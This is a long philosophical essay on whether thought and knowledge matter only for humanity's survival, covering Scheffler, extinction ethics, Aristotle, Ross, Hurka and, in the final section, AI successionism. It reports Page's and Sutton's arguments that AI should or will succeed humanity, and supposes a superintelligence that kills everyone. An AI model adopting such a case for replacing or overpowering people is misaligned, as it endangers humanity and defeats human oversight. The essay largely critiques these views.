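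We might be wrong to believe that these activities would lose their value if there were no future people. Scheffler doubts that we are wrong about cancer research, whose benefits really would disappear, but he can't decide about intellectual work. He imagines a scholar of Bulgarian military history who loses heart when he learns that no more children will be born. The scholar may be mistaken, and his research may be as valuable as ever, or he may have discovered that its value always depended on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler sees some appeal in both answers. Intellectual work is the case that matters most here, because hardly anyone denies that curing cancer is valuable mainly for what it does for people.

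### Should the last generation give up?

The book includes replies by other philosophers. According to Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Harry Frankfurt replies that we should still value whatever we value for its own sake, even after learning that humanity will end shortly after we die. An artist, for example, could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting or string quartet even if nobody would be around to admire it for more than thirty days after her death.

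Altshuler thinks this overlooks the difference between valuing a thing and valuing the work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, before anyone can find it. Frankfurt could still write his reply to Scheffler, but Altshuler suspects that most of us in his position wouldn't, even if we still found the subject interesting, because part of our satisfaction comes from making something for somebody.

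That may well be true of most writers, but it shows a need for readers, not specifically for readers in the distant future. Altshuler sees this problem and suggests that we want lasting approval so we can be sure our work isn't merely fashionable. But a mathematician in the infertile world could have colleagues for another fifty years, and most proofs today don't keep an audience that long. Losing the will to work also doesn't show that the work is worthless. If a painter became too depressed to get out of bed, we wouldn't conclude that her paintings had got worse.

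Susan Wolf presses this point, according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife*. She accepts that the news would disorient people at first, but sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, also argues that the two disasters might leave a good deal of value and meaning intact.

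Wolf uses an example from Scheffler's own lectures. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Nearly everybody thinks he should do it anyway. But if an end in billions of years doesn't make homework pointless, it isn't obvious why an end in eighty years should.

Scheffler agrees that this is puzzling. He thinks we need humanity to last for a long time after us, but not forever, and he isn't sure we have a reason for treating the two differently. His guess is that we can't comprehend billions of years. But if we stay calm about the distant end of humanity only because we can't imagine it, then perhaps Alvy is right and the rest of us are being obtuse. A better answer is that a long future gives most projects enough time to succeed. This explains why cancer researchers need a long future, but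 not why someone who has already proved a theorem would need one.

Scheffler grants that relief from severe pain would matter just as much in an infertile world, and that friendship would still matter a great deal. But friends usually have interests outside their friendship, and he thinks it would be hard to predict what would happen to the friendship if they lost those interests.

Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, improved one of Scheffler's tests. Scheffler had asked whether we would rather die sooner while humanity went on, or live longer as the only person on earth. People who choose to die sooner might only be afraid of being alone. In Kolodny's variant, the alternative is to live to old age and have humanity perish at the moment they die. Anyone who still chooses the shorter life must care about humanity's survival for some reason besides loneliness. Kolodny's published reply is mostly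 about a claim in the book's third lecture, that our lives would lose their value if we never died. He objects that even immortals would face deadlines. That is a good reason to doubt that people need to die for their projects to matter, but it doesn't affect the argument about future people.

Frankfurt and Wolf also object to Scheffler's suggestion that we are less egoistic than we thought. If the end of humanity would make my own life feel pointless, I have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue. According to the philosopher Mark Johnston in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little, since we would still depend on people we will never meet.

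According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife*, Frankfurt adds that we may want the species to continue just because natural selection gave us that desire. But Wilson thought selection had made people care about only the next few generations, so it is far from clear that we evolved such a desire. Even if we did, Scheffler had already pointed out that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love.

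### Source or condition?

Scheffler calls the survival of humanity a "condition" of other things mattering to us, but this dispute requires separating the conditions of a thing's value from its source, and his examples differ in this respect. Future patients are a large part of the *source* of the value of cancer research, since it is worth doing largely because it would help them. They can't be the source of the value of the historian's work in the same way, because his research wouldn't cure anyone. At most, its value depends on the *condition* that there will be later generations.

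Some projects don't seem to depend on future people for their worth. Altshuler points out that protecting the African rhino from human beings might become more urgent in the infertile world, because people would know they only had to keep it up for a few more decades before the rhinos were safe from us for good. The source's version of the argument covers all thought and technology, and these examples don't support it.

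Johnston warns against assuming too easily that what our values depend on is what matters most. Nothing would matter to us without the Big Bang, but nobody cares about it more than about their friends. Scheffler had considered a similar case, in which a mineral deficiency makes us lose confidence in our work. The deficiency would merely cause the loss, whereas the approaching end of humanity would strike us as a *reason* for it. He also thinks humanity's survival matters to us in its own right. That is a fair answer to the Big Bang comparison, but it doesn't make future people the source of everything else's worth.

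Johnston's most interesting objection is that human life could turn out to be a kind of Ponzi scheme, in which early investors get paid only as long as new ones keep joining. If a generation's lives can have value only when some later generation's lives have value too, then the last generation's lives have none. Neither do the lives of the generation before it, and so on back through history. Since humanity will end one day, this would mean that nobody's thinking, including Euclid's, has ever been worth anything.

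Scheffler could avoid this problem by requiring only that humanity continue for a good while, whether or not the later lives have value. If ten more generations were enough, only the last ten generations' work would be worthless. But it would then be strange for our work to gain any worth from people whose own work has none. Johnston says he would be at least as demoralized by a future of Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy as by no future at all.

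He concludes that some goods, including eating, conversation, music and using one's intellect, don't depend on what happens later. I can't enjoy having cured cancer if the cure never comes, but someone who follows a proof understands it there and then. The condition version is therefore plausible for work whose benefits come much later but much less plausible for understanding, so Scheffler's undecided historian might reasonably finish his book.

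### Why the end of humanity would be bad

Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) gives a different reason for the continuity view. Most people think that a couple has no duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy. But if no couple has that duty, it is hard to say why it would be wrong for every couple to decide not to have children. Frick answers that humanity itself has final value, as many people think an animal species or a culture does. The proper response to this value is to help humanity last, not to create as many people as possible, just as someone who wants to save the tiger needn't want there to be as many tigers as possible.

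This improves on simply asserting that humanity ought to continue. Frick also explains why humanity has this value, citing our capacities for complex language, rational thought, morality, art and scientific knowledge. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his argument to show that thinking is valuable only as a means to survival. They would be saying that humanity is worth preserving partly because it can think, and that thinking is worth having only because it helps preserve humanity, which is circular. A defender of continuity could avoid the circle by replying that humanity is worth preserving simply because it is ours, but she would still need an argument that nothing else is good for its own sake.

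The philosopher Émile Torres sorts views about the badness of extinction into three families, and separates the process of dying out from no longer existing. People who hold an *equivalence view* think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody suffered as a result, and the last person died peacefully, they would see nothing bad in it. Torres accepts a version of this view.

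Holders of a *further-loss view* think human extinction would be a tragedy even if nobody minded it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future.

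Finally, *pro-extinctionist views* hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed. David Benatar, for instance, thinks that coming into existence always harms a person. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing people to cause extinction.

The continuity view belongs with the further-loss views, which disagree about what would be lost. Some count all the happy lives people might have lived. Others count art and knowledge, or the chance to finish a complete scientific theory of the universe. Anyone who gives this last reason wants humanity to continue so that it can keep thinking, which is almost the reverse of valuing thought because it helps humanity continue. People can also oppose a dangerous technology without holding a further-loss view. An equivalence theorist has strong reason to oppose a machine that might kill eight billion people, because those deaths alone would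 be bad enough.

### Children and machines

Some recent writers apply a concern for future people to AI and automation. The French philosopher Marianne Durano, writing for the Catholic website Aleteia in September 2026, argues that humanity's extinction has already begun, because robots are to take the place of the children people no longer have. She quotes Jean-Louis Constanza, a co-founder of the French robotics company Wandercraft. He told a radio interviewer that by not having children over the past fifty years, countries had chosen AI, and now face mass poverty unless machines take over the work.

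Durano thinks Constanza has given away more than he meant to. She sees AI as a symptom, not the cause, of a humanity that has given up on building a future its children would want. If she is right, banning robots wouldn't raise the birth rate, and it would leave a smaller workforce to look after more old people. She complains that there are too few births, but she also attacks technology billionaires who have children on an industrial scale, such as Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, who boasts of about a hundred biological descendants through sperm donation. She clearly sees a difference between wanting humanity to have a future and wanting that future to be full of one's own genes.

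In the Daily Wire's *Can Robots Replace Children?*, Bobby Jindal, a former governor of Louisiana, and the political consultant Alex Castellanos make a similar case in economic terms. They are answering a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues, who, they say, found that shrinking populations have historically raised output per worker by enough to offset the loss of workers. In an earlier paper, from 2017, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found no sign that output per person had grown more slowly since 1990 in countries with faster-ageing populations, possibly because those countries adopted more robots.

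Jindal and Castellanos allow that this may be right, but they object that machines can't replace customers, and that each smaller generation will buy fewer homes and refrigerators. This objection isn't very convincing as it stands, since a country with half as many people needs only half as many refrigerators. Their better argument is that economists treat people mainly as workers, when people are also parents, neighbours and worshippers. If machines keep making us richer while our numbers shrink, they ask, "for what exactly are we becoming richer?"

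"For our descendants" isn't the only possible answer to this question. We might be getting richer so that people can live longer, read more, or do mathematics. The Daily Wire essay values inventing and dreaming alongside raising families, so it doesn't seem to treat everything else as merely a means to having children. It does argue that national income is a poor measure of how well a society is doing, but few people on either side of this dispute would disagree.

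The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller is more worried that AI will kill us. In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, an interview with Liron Shapira, he puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent and calls rushing to build superintelligent AI "frankly evil". He did early research on neural networks, and was already uneasy about autonomous machines by the time his first child was born in 1996. He thinks humanity is doing very well, so it can wait, even if making such machines safe takes thousands of years. Like Jonas, he refuses to risk humanity for the sake of an improvement, which supports only the limit version of the argument.

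One can worry about birth rates without believing that technology is valuable only if it helps humanity continue. *Are Children The Future?*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues for generous child allowances and free childcare because a slower decline in population would probably make people better off this century. It also welcomes automation and much longer lives, and suggests that an automated economy could provide well for everyone even with fewer births. It argues that people must remain free to have no children. The essay favors more births because people should flourish, and machines can serve that purpose too.

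### Four projects compared

The difference between the versions of the continuity view is easiest to see when we apply them to particular projects.

| Project | Source version | Condition version | Limit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | Valuable only as far as they help humanity last | Valuable for the children's own sake, if humanity has a future | Allowed |
| Asteroid deflection | Extremely valuable against an asteroid that could end humanity | Valuable, and it helps keep the condition true | Allowed, unless it creates more danger than it removes |
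| Pure mathematics | Valuable only for its possible uses | Valuable for its own sake, if humanity has a future | Allowed |
| Superintelligent AI | Valuable only if it makes humanity more likely to last | Its discoveries are valuable only if people have a future | Forbidden if the risk of ending humanity is too high |

Vaccines are a serious problem for the source version, though they seem like an easy case for all three. Humanity continued even though roughly half of all children died before adulthood for most of history. With eight billion people alive, saving one more child from measles makes almost no difference to whether the species survives. The source version therefore wrongly implies that the vaccine that saves her is worth almost nothing.

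Suppose the asteroid will arrive in thirty years, and a vaccine would let a five-year-old live until then. Applied strictly, the condition version makes the vaccine worthless, because humanity has no future. Scheffler avoids this conclusion by allowing that some things, such as relief from severe pain, would matter anyway. But anyone who makes an exception for the child's thirty years has to explain why what the child might learn in them doesn't also qualify.

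The source version is strongest when applied to asteroid deflection, but only for very large asteroids. A smaller one could destroy a city without threatening the species, and the source version gives us little reason to stop it. Under the limit version, whether to develop deflection technology depends partly on who would control it. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the earth could also push one towards it.

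The source and limit versions can give different answers about whether to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 3 per cent chance of dying out this century without the AI. Building it would cut that risk to 1 per cent but add a 5 per cent chance that the AI kills everyone. The total risk would be about 6 per cent, so the source version counts against building it. If the AI's own risk were only 1 per cent, the total would be about 2 per cent, and the source version would count in favour of building it. A limit that forbade creating any new risk of extinction would still rule it out. Jonas's rule gives no clear answer here, because humanity is at risk either way.

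Suppose someone builds the machine, and it kills everyone and then proves many beautiful theorems. The theorems are worthless on the source version, because they can't help humanity last, and on the condition version, because there is no human future. Someone who accepts only the limit can say that the theorems are worth something and that building the machine was still monstrous. Defenders of the source and condition versions might change their verdict if the machine itself counted as humanity's future. Scheffler briefly considers a new species of nonhuman persons appearing just as we die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good to us as our own survival.

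## The view that understanding is worth having for its own sake

### Diotima's other children

In Plato's *Symposium* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates repeats what the wise woman Diotima taught him about love. She said that mortal creatures want to last forever, and that the closest they can get is to leave behind something like themselves. Most people do this by having children. She described others as pregnant in soul, giving birth to poems, inventions, laws and virtue. Diotima thought these were the better children. She said that anyone who looked at Homer and Hesiod would rather have offspring like theirs, and that the Greeks had built many shrines to men for their laws and good deeds but none to anyone for his sons.

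Diotima's preference for poems over children sounds like the opposite of the continuity view, but she prefers poems partly because they last longer, so she is still judging by what survives. The *Iliad* lasted because generations of Greeks had children who learned to read it and copied it out. A defender of continuity could accept everything Diotima says about fame and conclude that a poet's fame depends on people continuing to have children.

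Later in the speech, Diotima goes beyond fame. Her ideal lover starts with one beautiful body, then learns to love all beautiful bodies, then souls, laws and the sciences, until he sees beauity itself, which never changes. She says that a life spent contemplating it is the one most worth living. This makes contemplation worthwhile whether or not it leaves anything behind, although Diotima soon adds that the man who sees beauty will bring forth true virtue, and become immortal if any human being can.

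### Aristotle on contemplation

Plato's pupil Aristotle argued in the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the happiest life is one of contemplation, by which he mainly meant thinking about truths one already knows. He argued that contemplation uses the best part of us and that we can keep it up longer than any other activity. A philosopher also needs few supplies and can think alone, while a generous man needs money to give away. Aristotle added that people love contemplation for its own sake, because it produces nothing beyond itself. He contrasted it with politics and war, which he thought always aim at something further, since only a murderous person would start a war for the sake of fighting.

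Aristotle argued that contemplation is valuable for its own sake because nothing further comes of it. But this shows only that if contemplation has any value, it must be valuable for its own sake. It doesn't show that contemplation has value, since twiddling one's thumbs also leads to nothing. Schopenhauer's praise of genius for being useless likewise doesn't show that genius is valuable.

Aristotle has a better argument a few pages earlier. He says we would want to see, remember and know things even if they brought us no pleasure, and that nobody would choose to keep a child's intellect for life, however much they enjoyed the things children enjoy. He is asking readers what they would choose if they set aside the usual benefits of thinking. Later defenders of the intellect mostly argue the same way, with more careful examples.

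### What is continuation for?

Near the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives an argument that applies to any view about what matters:

1. We choose some things for the sake of others. A craftsman makes bridles for riding, and cavalry ride in order to win wars.
2. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain of reasons would never end.
3. In that case nothing would make the earlier steps worth taking, and our desires would be empty.
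4. So if our desires are not empty, we must want something for its own sake.

Aristotle then looks for a single supreme good, but the argument doesn't establish that there is only one. One chain might end in friendship and another in geometry. A chain might also be circular, as when a man eats so that he can work and works so that he can eat. But if he had no other reason to eat or work, it would be hard to see why he should do either.

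A defender of the continuity view might say that a physicist's work matters because it helps humanity continue. We can then ask why humanity should continue. If she says that each generation exists only to produce the next, her answer leads to the endless chain of purposes that Aristotle warned about. If she says that people must continue so that they can love and learn, then she is counting learning as one of the things worth having for their own sake.

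Her best reply is that the chain stops at life itself. Parents, for example, don't usually ask what their baby is for. This answer is consistent with Aristotle's argument, which only requires the chain to stop somewhere.

But she still has to say what "life" includes. Aristotle agrees that everyone aims at life, but he calls life an activity, such as a musician's listening to tunes or a student's thinking about theoretical questions. If she means life in this sense, thinking is part of the end she wants to preserve. If she means bare survival, her goal would be met even if all of humanity fell into a dreamless sleep and machines fed the sleepers and produced new generations of them for a million years. Hardly anyone would think this a good future.

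She could reply that life includes love and play, and that thinking is good only because it serves them. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that everything else is valuable only because it helps humanity continue. She would also need a reason not to count understanding as valuable in itself, since Frick considered it part of what makes humanity worth preserving.

### Moore's empty universe and Ross's two worlds

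Moore proposed a way to test such lists in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*. We imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. The test is partly meant to stop us from assuming that whatever we can't do without must be good in itself. Moore thought people made this mistake about freedom, which he considered worthless alone, though it may be necessary for anything very good. Survival is an even clearer example of something we can't do without. Moore would have found almost nothing worth having in a universe of human beings who reproduced forever but never felt or understood anything.

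Moore thought that by far the most valuable things we know of are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. He held that knowledge has little or no value by itself, and that most of it matters chiefly because it is useful.

But he also thought that knowledge adds a great deal to other goods. He called this an *organic unity*, meaning that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts taken separately. Suppose someone spends eternity enjoying lovely scenery and the company of admirable friends, but the scenery and the friends are an illusion that never breaks down. Moore thought this was much worse than having the same experiences of real scenery and real friends, partly because the person's beliefs are false. So he thought knowing the truth is an essential part of the best things in life, even though it isn't one of those things itself.

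Korsgaard's example of an enamelled pan shows a weakness in Moore's isolation test. The pan would fail the test because nobody could cook with it in an otherwise empty universe, yet a cook may still treasure it for its own sake. Understanding and humanity's continuation might also fail the test and still have final value, so the test can't by itself refute the continuity view.

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where pleasure went to the virtuous to the same extent. The only difference was that people in one world understood far more about the nature and laws of the universe. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the world with more understanding was better. He therefore counted knowledge as good in itself, alongside virtue, pleasure and the just distribution of pleasure.

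To apply Ross's comparison to the continuity view, suppose both worlds last equally long, each with ten thousand generations of kind, cheerful people. In the first, people know why the stars shine and how their species began. In the second, they believe the stars are holes in a black cloth, and the mistake never harms them. According to the source version of the continuity view, neither world is better. Most readers will probably agree with Ross that the first is better, which is incompatible with the source version.

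Some people who agree with Ross that the world with more knowledge is better may be unknowingly counting the pleasure they'd expect from better medicine and livelier conversation, which his comparison excludes. The comparison also doesn't establish *how much* better that world is. Someone could agree with Ross and still think that one more generation of people would be worth far more than all the extra knowledge.

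### Why gravity beats grass

If knowledge is good in itself, it seems we should be eager to count the blades of grass on our lawns. Ross answered that knowledge of general principles is worth more than knowledge of isolated facts, especially when the principles explain a lot. Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, has developed this idea since his book *Perfectionism* (1993).

Perfectionism is the theory that developing and exercising central human capacities, such as reasoning, is good in itself. Hurka originally derived this from an account of human nature. In *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* (2014), he explains that he has become less confident that the best explanations of human behaviour pick out all the properties worth developing and no others. He now prefers to value knowledge and achievement directly. This seems wise, since a theory based on human nature has to explain why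 reasoning is worth developing when other human tendencies, such as holding grudges, are not.

In a lecture at Oxford, Hurka (2024) described two ways knowledge can be general. *Intrinsic generality* is how much of the world a truth covers. *Relative generality* is how many other truths a person has used that truth to explain.

Hurka holds that knowing a truth is worth more when the truth has more intrinsic generality, meaning that it covers more. Newton's law of gravitation covers everything that has mass, so it has far more intrinsic generality than a count of the blades of grass on one lawn on one day. This value doesn't rise in proportion to how much a truth covers, because then one scientific law would be worth more than everything else a person knows. Each increase in coverage adds less value than the one before, and the total has an upper limit.

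To illustrate relative generality, Hurka uses a deliberately simple scoring system. A truth gets one point for being known and another for each truth it has helped the person explain. The gardener can't explain anything with his number, so it scores one. Suppose the student uses the law to explain why planets and comets move in ellipses and why the moon raises tides. She then uses the ellipses to explain why Halley's comet keeps coming back and why the earth is nearer the sun in January than in July. She uses the tides to explain why most coasts have two high tides a day and why the highest come around the new and full moon.

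Her law scores seven, one for itself and one for each of the six other truths it helps explain. The ellipses and the tides score three each, and the four facts at the bottom score one each, so her knowledge scores 17 in total. If she had memorized the same seven truths without seeing any connection between them, the total would be only seven.

Hurka does not rely on the exact numbers, and he adds refinements that the scoring omits. He thinks it is better to explain different kinds of things, as Newton did when he explained falling bodies and planets with one theory. He also thinks it is better to know that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know only that the figure is between eight and twelve.

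Physics doesn't always rank highest on this scale. Hurka once passed a pond north of Toronto that biologists seemed to be studying. He supposed that they could explain how changes in the water's temperature affected each species in it. They could have understood a great deal, even though their subject was only a pond. The same is true of someone who understands a friend's personality or the popular music of the 1960s well.

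The scale offers a reply to people who cite trivia to mock the value of knowledge. An interviewer at Harvard once asked Hurka whether knowing the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island was good in itself. He now gives such knowledge a value so small that collecting it is nearly always a waste of time. But the scale only organizes judgements we already make about which knowledge is better, so a score of 17 wouldn't persuade someone who saw nothing good in the student's understanding.

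### The capacity and its use

Intelligence is a capacity, and a capacity that nobody ever uses is a poor candidate for final value. A girl could be born with the greatest mathematical gift in history and sleep without dreaming from birth until she dies at eighty. Her gift would have existed for eighty years, but it is hard to see what would be good about that. We would call it a terrible waste, which suggests that we care about the use she could have made of it. Aristotle similarly says that happiness can't be a disposition, since a person could have a disposition while sleeping through his whole life. We would owe the girl care and respect, but we would owe her just as much if she had no gift.

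Taken literally, then, the claim that *intelligence* is valuable in itself is weaker than the claim that using it is. But people can use intelligence well and still get things wrong. Ptolemy reasoned brilliantly about the heavens but wrongly put the earth at their centre. Von Kriegstein (2024) objects that one form of perfectionism isn't sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure, since knowledge and achievement both require success. Hurka's scoring offers a compromise. If a false belief that someone has good reason to hold is worth half as much as knowledge, replacing the student's law with a false but well-supported one would reduce its score from seven to three and a half. The true beliefs below it would keep their full value.

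A third candidate is the understanding that thinking leads to. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, describes this as grasping how the parts of the world are systematically related, and notes that several scholars think this is roughly what the Greek word *episteme* meant. A person with a good enough teacher can gain understanding without much effort, but the philosopher Sasha Mudd, in a column for Prospect, argues that we rightly value learning apart from its results. She worries that AI will tempt people to skip it by giving them quicker routes to answers. Aristotle thought that people who already know spend their time more pleasantly than people who are still finding out. He and Mudd could both be right, since understanding something and working it out could each be good in itself.

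Working something out is an achievement, which in Hurka's account means reaching a goal through one's own competence. An amateur golfer whose wild shot happens to land beside the hole hasn't achieved much. A mathematician who finds a proof after seven years has achieved something that a reader who follows it in an afternoon hasn't, even if both understand it equally well.

Achievement shows how something can serve survival and still have final value. Aristotle says at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that when an activity aims at a separate product, the product is better than the activity. Hurka disagrees, holding that an activity can be worth more than its goal. Getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing in itself, yet people reasonably admire those who master golf. An activity can also have value of its own when its goal matters a great deal. A navigator who uses the stars to bring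 a canoe across two thousand miles of ocean is trying to keep his crew alive, but the thinking involved can be valuable in itself as well as for the lives it saves. So even if people had only ever used their intelligence to stay alive, it wouldn't follow that using it had only instrumental value.

Achievement and understanding also depend on the future in different ways. Hurka uses Derek Parfit's example of someone who works to save Venice. Whether her work was an achievement depends on whether the city survives after her death because of her efforts. Hurka thinks the value of understanding at a given time more plausibly depends on what it helps a person understand then. That fits the view that Scheffler's asteroid would ruin cancer research but not the pleasure of following a proof. He thinks Scheffler's own conclusion is wildly exaggerated, and says he would go on playing golf and doing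 philosophy if humanity had only thirty years left. But he agrees that goals connecting us with past and future generations have some extra value.

### Would only a clever person think this?

After reviewing the ways people live, Aristotle concluded that philosophers are the happiest and the dearest to the gods. He was a philosopher himself, which makes his conclusion less convincing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross used the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as his evidence, and such people are likely to value understanding already. Someone who had spent her life nursing or farming might have compared his two worlds differently.

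This is a good reason to distrust Aristotle's ranking of lives, but a weaker reason to doubt that understanding has any final value, because people who have never read a philosopher also want to know things for no further purpose. A widow may spend years finding out how her husband died in a war, even though the truth can't bring him back and will probably hurt her. Ross also accepted that some moral convictions are mistaken and thought we should give them up when they conflict with others that stand up better to reflection.

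The philosopher Gwen Bradford objects that if complexity made something an achievement, then an ordinary conversation would be one, since speaking English is extremely complex. Hurka replies that conversation is a significant achievement. We overlook it because nearly everyone can do it, so it doesn't make one person's life better than another's. But it can still be good, just as pleasure would still be good if everyone enjoyed the same amount.

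A more serious worry is that this view ranks people by ability. Aristotle thought that people are happy just to the extent that they contemplate, and he said that slaves have no share in happiness. Hurka's scale doesn't imply that, but it does imply that the student has more of one good than somebody who could never follow her explanations.

It doesn't follow that the student matters more. A fast runner has more athletic achievement than a slow one, but that is no reason to treat her broken leg first. How much good a life contains is different from how much weight we should give the person living it. Understanding also isn't the only good. Hurka lists pleasure, achievement, virtue and friendship too, according to a review of another of his books, *The Best Things in Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and someone who will never understand gravity can have plenty of these. Bradford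 measures achievement by effort, so on her view a disabled person who struggles to tie a shoelace may achieve something that most people don't. Hurka doesn't deny that this has value, but he insists that a virtuoso's effortless performance does too.

This view can still lead to unfairness, because a government that set out to produce as much understanding as possible might spend its money on gifted children and neglect the rest. That is a reason to combine the value of understanding with a principle of fair shares. A government that wanted to maximize pleasure would need the same principle, so that it didn't spend everything on people who are easily pleased. The source version of the continuity view has the same problem, since it would value each person's thinking by how much it helped the species last.

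### What hedonists say

Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, have a different objection. They agree that a life of discovery can be wonderful, but only because of how it feels to live it. In their view, the thrill of finally understanding a proof is good in itself, and the understanding is just how we get the thrill.

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel, quoted in Grimm (2008), observed that people want to understand the world so badly that they invent myths when they have nothing better. A hedonist can easily explain this, since a myth may be just as satisfying as the truth, but even satisfied believers usually want their myths to be true. A woman who learned that the theory she had loved for forty years was nonsense would feel that she had been wrong about something important to her, even though the theory had given her pleasure.

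Hedonists can answer that we have learned to dread error because mistakes usually hurt us eventually. Moore anticipated this by making the illusion in his example permanent, so that it never disappoints anyone. A determined hedonist will say that the deceived person is missing nothing, and no argument is likely to change that hedonist's mind, but everyone else has some reason to think that understanding matters apart from how it feels.

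Valuing both understanding and pleasure also raises difficulties. Hurka (2019) asks whether impressive enough knowledge or achievement could make up for having no pleasure, and whether intense enough pleasures could make a mindless life ideal. Many people would answer no to both. One explanation is that understanding is at its best when the person enjoys it, as Moore thought about beauty. Understanding would then be part of what is good about the experience, rather than just its cause.

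Hedonism does not support the continuity view. A hedonist wants humanity to continue only if its future contains more pleasure than pain, so she gives survival no final value, just as she gives none to geometry.

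## The view that artificial minds have value of their own and may succeed us

If understanding is worth having for its own sake, it may not matter whether a person or a machine has it. Some people who accept this want artificial minds to exist alongside ours, while others want them to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel writes about the latter, called AI successionists, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). By her definition, quoted in Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), they see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humanity went extinct.

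### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the rise of machines to the origin of life as described in a theory by the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. In this theory, clay crystals were the first things on earth to copy themselves. Some crystals came to use carbon compounds as helpful parts, and eventually the carbon compounds could copy themselves without the clay. Moravec expected that machines, which we build because they are useful, would likewise one day be able to design and build their successors without our help.

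He thought people would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then fade away, like elderly parents whose children have gone out into the world. He expected the machines to remember almost everything about us and to make us proud, so this didn't sadden him. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his joke that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes him calling future machines "ourselves in more potent form".

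Comparing artificial minds to children is less comforting than it sounds, because children succeed parents who would have died anyway, while humanity doesn't have to die out in the next few centuries. Machines that replaced humanity would take the place of future generations of people who could otherwise have lived.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party in California between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome would almost certainly be good. Musk asked how he could be so sure that digital minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page accused him of being a *speciesist*, someone who treats other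 beings as inferior merely because of their species or, in this case, because they are made of silicon.

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that sums up Page's advice as "let the best minds win". "Best" is ambiguous here, as "fittest" was in Spencer's work. It could mean the most valuable minds or the ones most able to win, and winning a struggle is evidence only of the second.

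The charge of speciesism is more serious, but it could refer to either of two attitudes. One is thinking that a machine's suffering wouldn't count because the machine isn't human, which is hard to defend if the machine can suffer. The other is wanting humans to continue even if something else could use the planet better. Musk could hold the second without the first, just as villagers can object to losing their village without thinking the newcomers inferior.

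The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this second attitude in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He thought the universe has no point of view, so people are neither important nor unimportant to it, but they are important to us, and that importance needs no further support. He also thought favouring human beings is unlike racism. A racist who has to defend himself usually claims that the people he despises are stupid or dishonest, because their colour alone doesn't sound like a reason. But nearly everybody accepts "she's a human being" as a reason to pull a stranger out of a river.

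Williams imagined kind, fair and far-sighted aliens who study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some people might be persuaded and want to help. Williams thought the right response to these people was to ask, "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized the term "speciesism", replied in "Speciesism and Moral Status" (2009) that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. He is right that loyalty can't justify everything. A mother may pay for her own daughter's piano lessons even if another child would benefit more from them, but she may not rob the other child to do it. Likewise, loyalty to humanity wouldn't justify tormenting a conscious machine. It could still justify refusing to let one replace us, and Musk's argument at the party required only that.

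### Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
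3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument. The last step is the most doubtful, since the cleverest people rarely run countries, and power also depends on money, weapons and friends. But Sutton could answer that differences in intelligence among people are small, and that the much larger difference between people and chimpanzees has left chimpanzees with very little say in what happens to them.

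Even if the argument succeeds, it only predicts succession and doesn't show that succession would be good. Sutton therefore has separate reasons for thinking positively about it.

One argument for this view is that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. That seems true, but understanding something doesn't create an obligation to it, so people could have this success without giving the machine any power.

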